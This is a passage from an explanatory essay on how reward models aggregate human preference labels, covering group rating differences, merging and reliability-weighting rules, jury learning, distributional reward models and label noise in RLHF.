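Here n is the number of responses, and the sum runs over all of them. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the model can give any response any score.

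In a hypothetical case, annotators compare three replies to the grieving user: a warm one, a prudent one and a brisk list of phone numbers. Sixty percent rank them warm, prudent, brisk, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them prudent, brisk, warm. The warm reply wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. The prudent reply wins only 40% of its comparisons with the warm one but all of its comparisons with the brisk one, for an average of 70%. A reward model fitted to these choices scores the prudent reply about 0.3 points above the warm one, as if 58% of annotators preferred it to the warm one.

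This may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks the prudent reply last and 40% rank the warm one last. But the warm reply would have won if the developer had left out the brisk one. The choice of responses to compare therefore affects which group's preferred reply wins, even when the pool stays the same.

Borda count also rewards tactical voting. If the larger group pretended to prefer the brisk reply to the prudent one, the prudent reply's average would fall to 40% and the warm reply would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn about this incentive, although to act on it, a paid annotator would have to know roughly how others were voting and care about the result.

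Strength of preference has little influence on the count. In the college-admissions example, a low-income student who benefits greatly from grant information gets one vote, as does a richer student who is mildly annoyed at reading it. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward model still ranks responses by average benefit if annotators' differences follow the same random pattern for every response. They also prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. Numerical scores could capture it, but they would give more influence to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues say could be dangerous.

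### Ratings from the US and Germany

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models tuned on different groups' ratings behave differently. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five responses from a shared set of 1,761 responses to gender-related prompts, so each response had about three raters. They rated each response for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity and openness, stereotypical bias, and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings.

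The table shows the seven statistically significant demographic differences. An odds ratio of 0.821 means that men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. Ali and colleagues describe this as men rating responses "18% less toxic", which sounds like a difference in the ratings themselves. The last column converts each odds ratio into a share of people, assuming that 40% of the reference group agree that a response has the quality being rated.

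| Comparison | Quality | Odds ratio | Share agreeing, if 40% of the reference group agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | Toxicity | 0.821 | 35% |
| Men, compared with women | Stereotypical bias | 0.791 | 35% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Sensitivity | 1.279 | 46% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.271 | 46% |
| Black, compared with White | Sensitivity | 1.582 | 51% |
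| Black, compared with White | Emotional awareness | 1.436 | 49% |
| Aged 51–60, compared with 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.594 | 28% |

Unlike the POPQUORN analysis, this one accounted for some individuals being stricter than others. However, it tested 70 differences, and three or four of those would be significant by chance. The two results for conservatives have the weakest statistical support. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

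Members of the same group also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White raters, 0.38 among men and among women, 0.39 among liberals and 0.44 among Black raters. A model tuned on one group's ratings therefore learns an average of that group's differing views.

### Tuning on one group at a time

Ali and colleagues used DPO to tune seven open models on equal numbers of ratings from two contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini then scored the tuned models' responses for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness as yes or no.

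Models tuned on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models tuned on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 0.046 higher with White raters' than with Black raters'. The paper's introduction gives these three differences as 3.4, 5.0 and 4.7 percentage points. For emotional awareness, about five more responses in a hundred were judged emotionally aware, while the toxicity difference is a small shift along a scale. Tuning on ratings of one quality had no significant effect on the other.

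Surprisingly, models tuned on Black and conservative raters' scores did worse on emotional awareness, even though these raters had given the original responses higher scores for it. A group's tendency to score everything higher or lower can't explain this, since it wouldn't change which response wins. GPT-4o-mini's judgements may match those of White and liberal raters more closely. A model tuned on Black raters' scores could then seem more emotionally aware to Black users and still get a lower score from GPT-4o-mini. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time, but nobody asked members of each group to judge the models tuned on their ratings.

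The training pairs may also have been noisy. DPO needs a better and a worse response to each prompt, but each participant rated five items drawn at random, so two responses to the same prompt usually had different raters. Many pairs probably compared scores from different people, so a response could be labeled better partly because its rater was more lenient.

These results show that group ratings can change a model, but they are a poor guide to how much such ratings would change a current assistant. One uncensored 7-billion-parameter model wrote all the responses, sometimes with instructions to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person. The seven tuned models were also uncensored, so their toxicity could fall much further than that of a model with safety training. Two of them scored about 24% and 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random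 guessing scores 25%.

The training method also made a larger difference than the annotator group. When Ali and colleagues trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, reduced it by 0.020.

### Merging the ratings

Ali and colleagues tuned models on the same toxicity ratings combined in five ways, and the method of combining them had the largest effects in the study. The numbers of ratings below are estimates based on the size of the dataset and the rate of disagreement.

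| Rule | Ratings left, approximately | Change in toxicity from the untuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings for each response | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating, breaking ties at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Keep one rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only responses on which all raters agreed | 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that inclusive methods make models safer. But averaging, which like majority vote merges each response's ratings into one, reduced toxicity almost as much as keeping every rating did.

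Majority vote probably did badly because three raters choosing among five options often give three different answers. Majority vote then picks one at random, which is the same as keeping one rater's rating, and the two rules had similar results. The full-consensus model was also at a disadvantage because it had about one-twentieth as many ratings as the model trained on everything. The experiment is good evidence against using majority vote with three raters and a five-point scale. It is weaker evidence about preserving minority views, since it measured only how far toxicity fell and not whether the model came closer to what any group wanted.

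Majority vote can also exaggerate a preference when annotators choose between two responses. In the 60:40 pool, individual annotators choose A 54% of the time. If five people label each such pair, A wins the majority vote 57% of the time, and with 101 people it wins 79% of the time. A reward model trained on the winners would therefore give A a larger lead as the number of annotators per pair grew, although the population's preference stayed the same. Training on all the individual labels keeps the lead at 0.16.

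### Weighting annotators by reliability

A developer may want careful annotators to count for more than careless ones. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method estimates each annotator's reliability without knowing any correct answers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to preference labels. The method needs several labels for each pair of outputs and a record of who gave each one.

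1. The algorithm starts with a guess at the true preference for each pair, such as the majority vote. The possible answers are A, B and a tie.
2. For each annotator, it estimates how often they give each label when the true preference is A, B or a tie.
3. It recalculates the probability of each true preference, using

   P(true = t | labels) ∝ π_t × Π_j C_j(t, label_j)

   where π_t is how common preference t is overall and C_j(t, label_j) is the chance that annotator j gives their label when the truth is t.
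4. It repeats the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

Huang and colleagues then train on the inferred winners, drop the inferred ties, and give more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. Disagreement lowers a pair's weight only moderately, never below one-half. The researchers report better results than standard baselines.

The method assumes that each pair has one true preference. Huang and colleagues describe this as a statistical device rather than a claim that one answer is objectively correct, but the method can still underrate experts. Suppose seven lay annotators and three employment lawyers label 100 pairs. They all agree on 60, but on the other 40 the better answer mentions a legal deadline, and only the lawyers notice. Because the algorithm starts from the majority vote, the lawyers appear to be right only 60% of the time, and the lay annotators, allowing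 for a few slips, 95%.

In a version with two options and one accuracy q for each annotator, a vote has a weight of log[q/(1 − q)], which is 0.41 for each lawyer and 2.94 for each lay annotator. The lawyers have less weight because they noticed something the lay annotators missed. If all three lawyers chose A on a later pair and a single lay annotator chose B, the algorithm would pick B.

If the lay annotators instead made their mistakes on different pairs, the majority would usually be right. The lawyers would then match it more often than anyone else, and their votes would get the highest weights. Dawid–Skene weighting therefore favours experts when lay errors are scattered but penalises them when lay annotators make the same mistakes. A developer can guard against the second case by including pairs with verified answers, so that the algorithm doesn't infer the correct labels from agreement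 alone.

Published tests of methods for combining annotators' labels often use scattered errors. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated annotators who chose the right category with a fixed probability. Dawid–Skene recovered six to seven percentage points more correct labels than majority vote, but only 3.0 to 3.5 points more when the simulation included no adversarial annotators. A simpler rule, which raised annotators' weights whenever they matched the consensus, barely beat majority vote. Experts and mediocre annotators typically ended up with the same maximum weight, because both agreed with the consensus more often than not.

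Weighting pairs by agreement can also reduce a minority's influence without rating any individual annotator. *RA-DPO* (2026) trains models to detect sexism, using the majority label as the chosen response and the opposite label as the rejected one. Pairs with at least five-sixths agreement appear twice in the training data. If two annotators in six see sexism that the other four don't, the model learns to reject the two annotators' label. This makes sense if the two misread the text, but not if they recognised an insult that the others had never encountered.

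Chatbot users who choose between two responses pose a related problem, because a company can't screen them or repeat their questions. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) generate one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Like Liu and colleagues, they assume that people choose at random when they are inattentive. If attentive people prefer the stronger model 70% of the time, a user who picks it only half the time appears inattentive, and the method removes their labels. But that user may prefer the weaker model's shorter answers. Cai and Li suggest grouping users when their questions differ, which might also help when their tastes differ.

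### Keeping annotators separate

Another approach is to predict each annotator's judgement and combine the predictions later. An annotator-specific reward model takes the prompt x, the response y and the annotator's identity, and outputs a score r(x, y, annotator). A shared network learns what the labels have in common, and a small set of numbers for each annotator represents how their preferences differ. Training uses the same loss as before, with this new score.

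The developer then has to decide how to combine the scores. Averaging them would restore some of the influence of a minority with strong preferences, but only if the scores are comparable between people, and choices alone don't guarantee that. The model also needs many labels from each annotator. With only five or ten, it would mostly learn the annotator's mistakes, and for a new annotator it has no labels to learn from.

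In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, the developer explicitly chooses who decides by specifying a jury, such as six counsellors and six lay users. The system draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts each one's judgement and combines the predictions, then repeats this with other draws. In the opening example, a jury with equal numbers from the two groups would be evenly split, regardless of which group had supplied more labels.

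A jury can't represent people whom the developer never recruited. If the dataset contains only three counsellors, a jury of six counsellors has to use the same people more than once. Filling seats by demographic group is also risky because age, sex and ethnicity predict individual judgements poorly. Annotators' past choices would probably be a better basis for picking jurors.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning doesn't need annotators' identities. Their reward model gives each response a range of scores instead of a single one. In the simpler version, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the loss when an annotator chooses A over B is

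−log Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide range indicates that something missing from the data, such as who the annotator was, affects how people judge the response. A second version estimates the probability of each of several possible scores.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on Anthropic's early preference data, in which some annotators had been told to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They removed the record of which instruction applied. They then measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safety training.

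| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional (several possible scores), both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same distributional model, using the low end of each range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model did worse than the standard one until the researchers judged each response by the low end of its range. This penalises responses that some annotators would strongly dislike, which is sensible for instructions on making a weapon. But it could also make the model avoid a religious reply to a grieving user that many believers would value. The experiment mixed two sets of instructions rather than two groups of people, so it doesn't show that the method can detect differences in background. Even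 if it could, a wide range wouldn't show which group disliked the response.

### How much noise a reward model tolerates

Complex weighting may be unnecessary if the only aim is to handle random mistakes. Liu and colleagues cite work that found error rates above 20% in many preference datasets, but reward models trained on such data still work.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed 30% of the labels in four public datasets. Reward models trained on the altered data kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and they concluded that performance holds up until 30–40% of labels are reversed. This overstates how well the worst-affected models performed, because guessing already gets 50%. A model that starts at 70% accuracy and keeps 79% of it is right only 55% of the time.

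Randomly reversing labels does little damage because it rarely changes which response most labels favour. If 90% of annotators prefer A, reversing 30% of labels at random leaves A with 66%, and the fitted reward gap shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.7. Shen and colleagues found that noise pulled predicted probabilities towards 50%, which a simple accuracy score doesn't show. The language model would then get a weaker push towards A under the same drift penalty.

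*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some preference labels with random ones, some of which were correct by chance. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 84.3% with the original labels to 80.4% with a quarter of them randomised and 75.7% with half. The effect on the tuned language model is less gradual. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that ten extra percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%.

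The annotator pool still matters because errors in real preference data are not spread evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. If every annotator overlooks errors about legal deadlines, the labels on those pairs will all be skewed the same way, leaving no correct majority. If such pairs made up 2% of the dataset, overall accuracy would hardly change, but the model could be wrong almost every time someone asked about a deadline. The noise experiments did not test shared errors of this kind.

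### More pairs or more annotators

A developer who can afford 30,000 labels could collect one for each of 30,000 response pairs, or five for each of 6,000. If each annotator independently picks the better response 75% of the time, 25% of the single labels will be wrong, compared with about 10% of the labels decided by a majority of five.

For training a reward model, the noise results favour collecting more pairs, at least until the extra pairs stop adding much. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling a dataset of summaries raised accuracy by 1.1%. In their own experiments, the dataset that benefited most gained 2.4% to 4.7% with each doubling. On RewardBench, more data often didn't help, and training on 10,000 examples from a safety dataset beat training on 140,000 of Anthropic's, so relevance can matter more than quantity. This evidence is only indirect, because Shen and colleagues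 did not compare more pairs with more annotators at the same cost.

When each pair has only one label, a minority preference looks the same as a mistake. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on how many reversed labels any method can identify from single labels. A surprising choice is noticeable when one response is clearly better, but not when the two are close in quality, which is where taste matters most.

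A developer who can collect 30,000 labels could combine the two designs by getting one label for each of 25,000 pairs and ten labels for each of 500 pairs, with five from each of two groups. The single labels would give the reward model a wide range of examples. The repeated labels would show how often the groups prefer different responses, as the repeated judgements in Community Alignment do.

Specialists are expensive, so it makes sense to use them only where their knowledge is likely to change the label. It is safer to select pairs by subject, and to have specialists check a random sample of the pairs on which lay annotators agree, than to send specialists only the pairs that divide lay annotators. Lay annotators can agree on a faulty response when it is very appealing. In the example of the missing deadline, suppose 10% of lay annotators notice the omission and 90% of the rest prefer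 the faulty answer. About 80% of lay annotators would then choose it, and the pair would not appear to need a specialist.

Lay labels can also outweigh specialist labels in the training data. With the original figures for that example, 45% of lay annotators and 80% of lawyers choose the better answer. If lawyers supply 5% of the labels on such pairs, the better answer gets only 47% of the choices, and the reward model learns to score the faulty one higher. Each lawyer's label would have to count slightly more than three times as much as a lay label to reverse this. Alternatively, the developer could use only the lawyers' labels for legal accuracy and keep the lay labels for tone, where the annotator's role is different.
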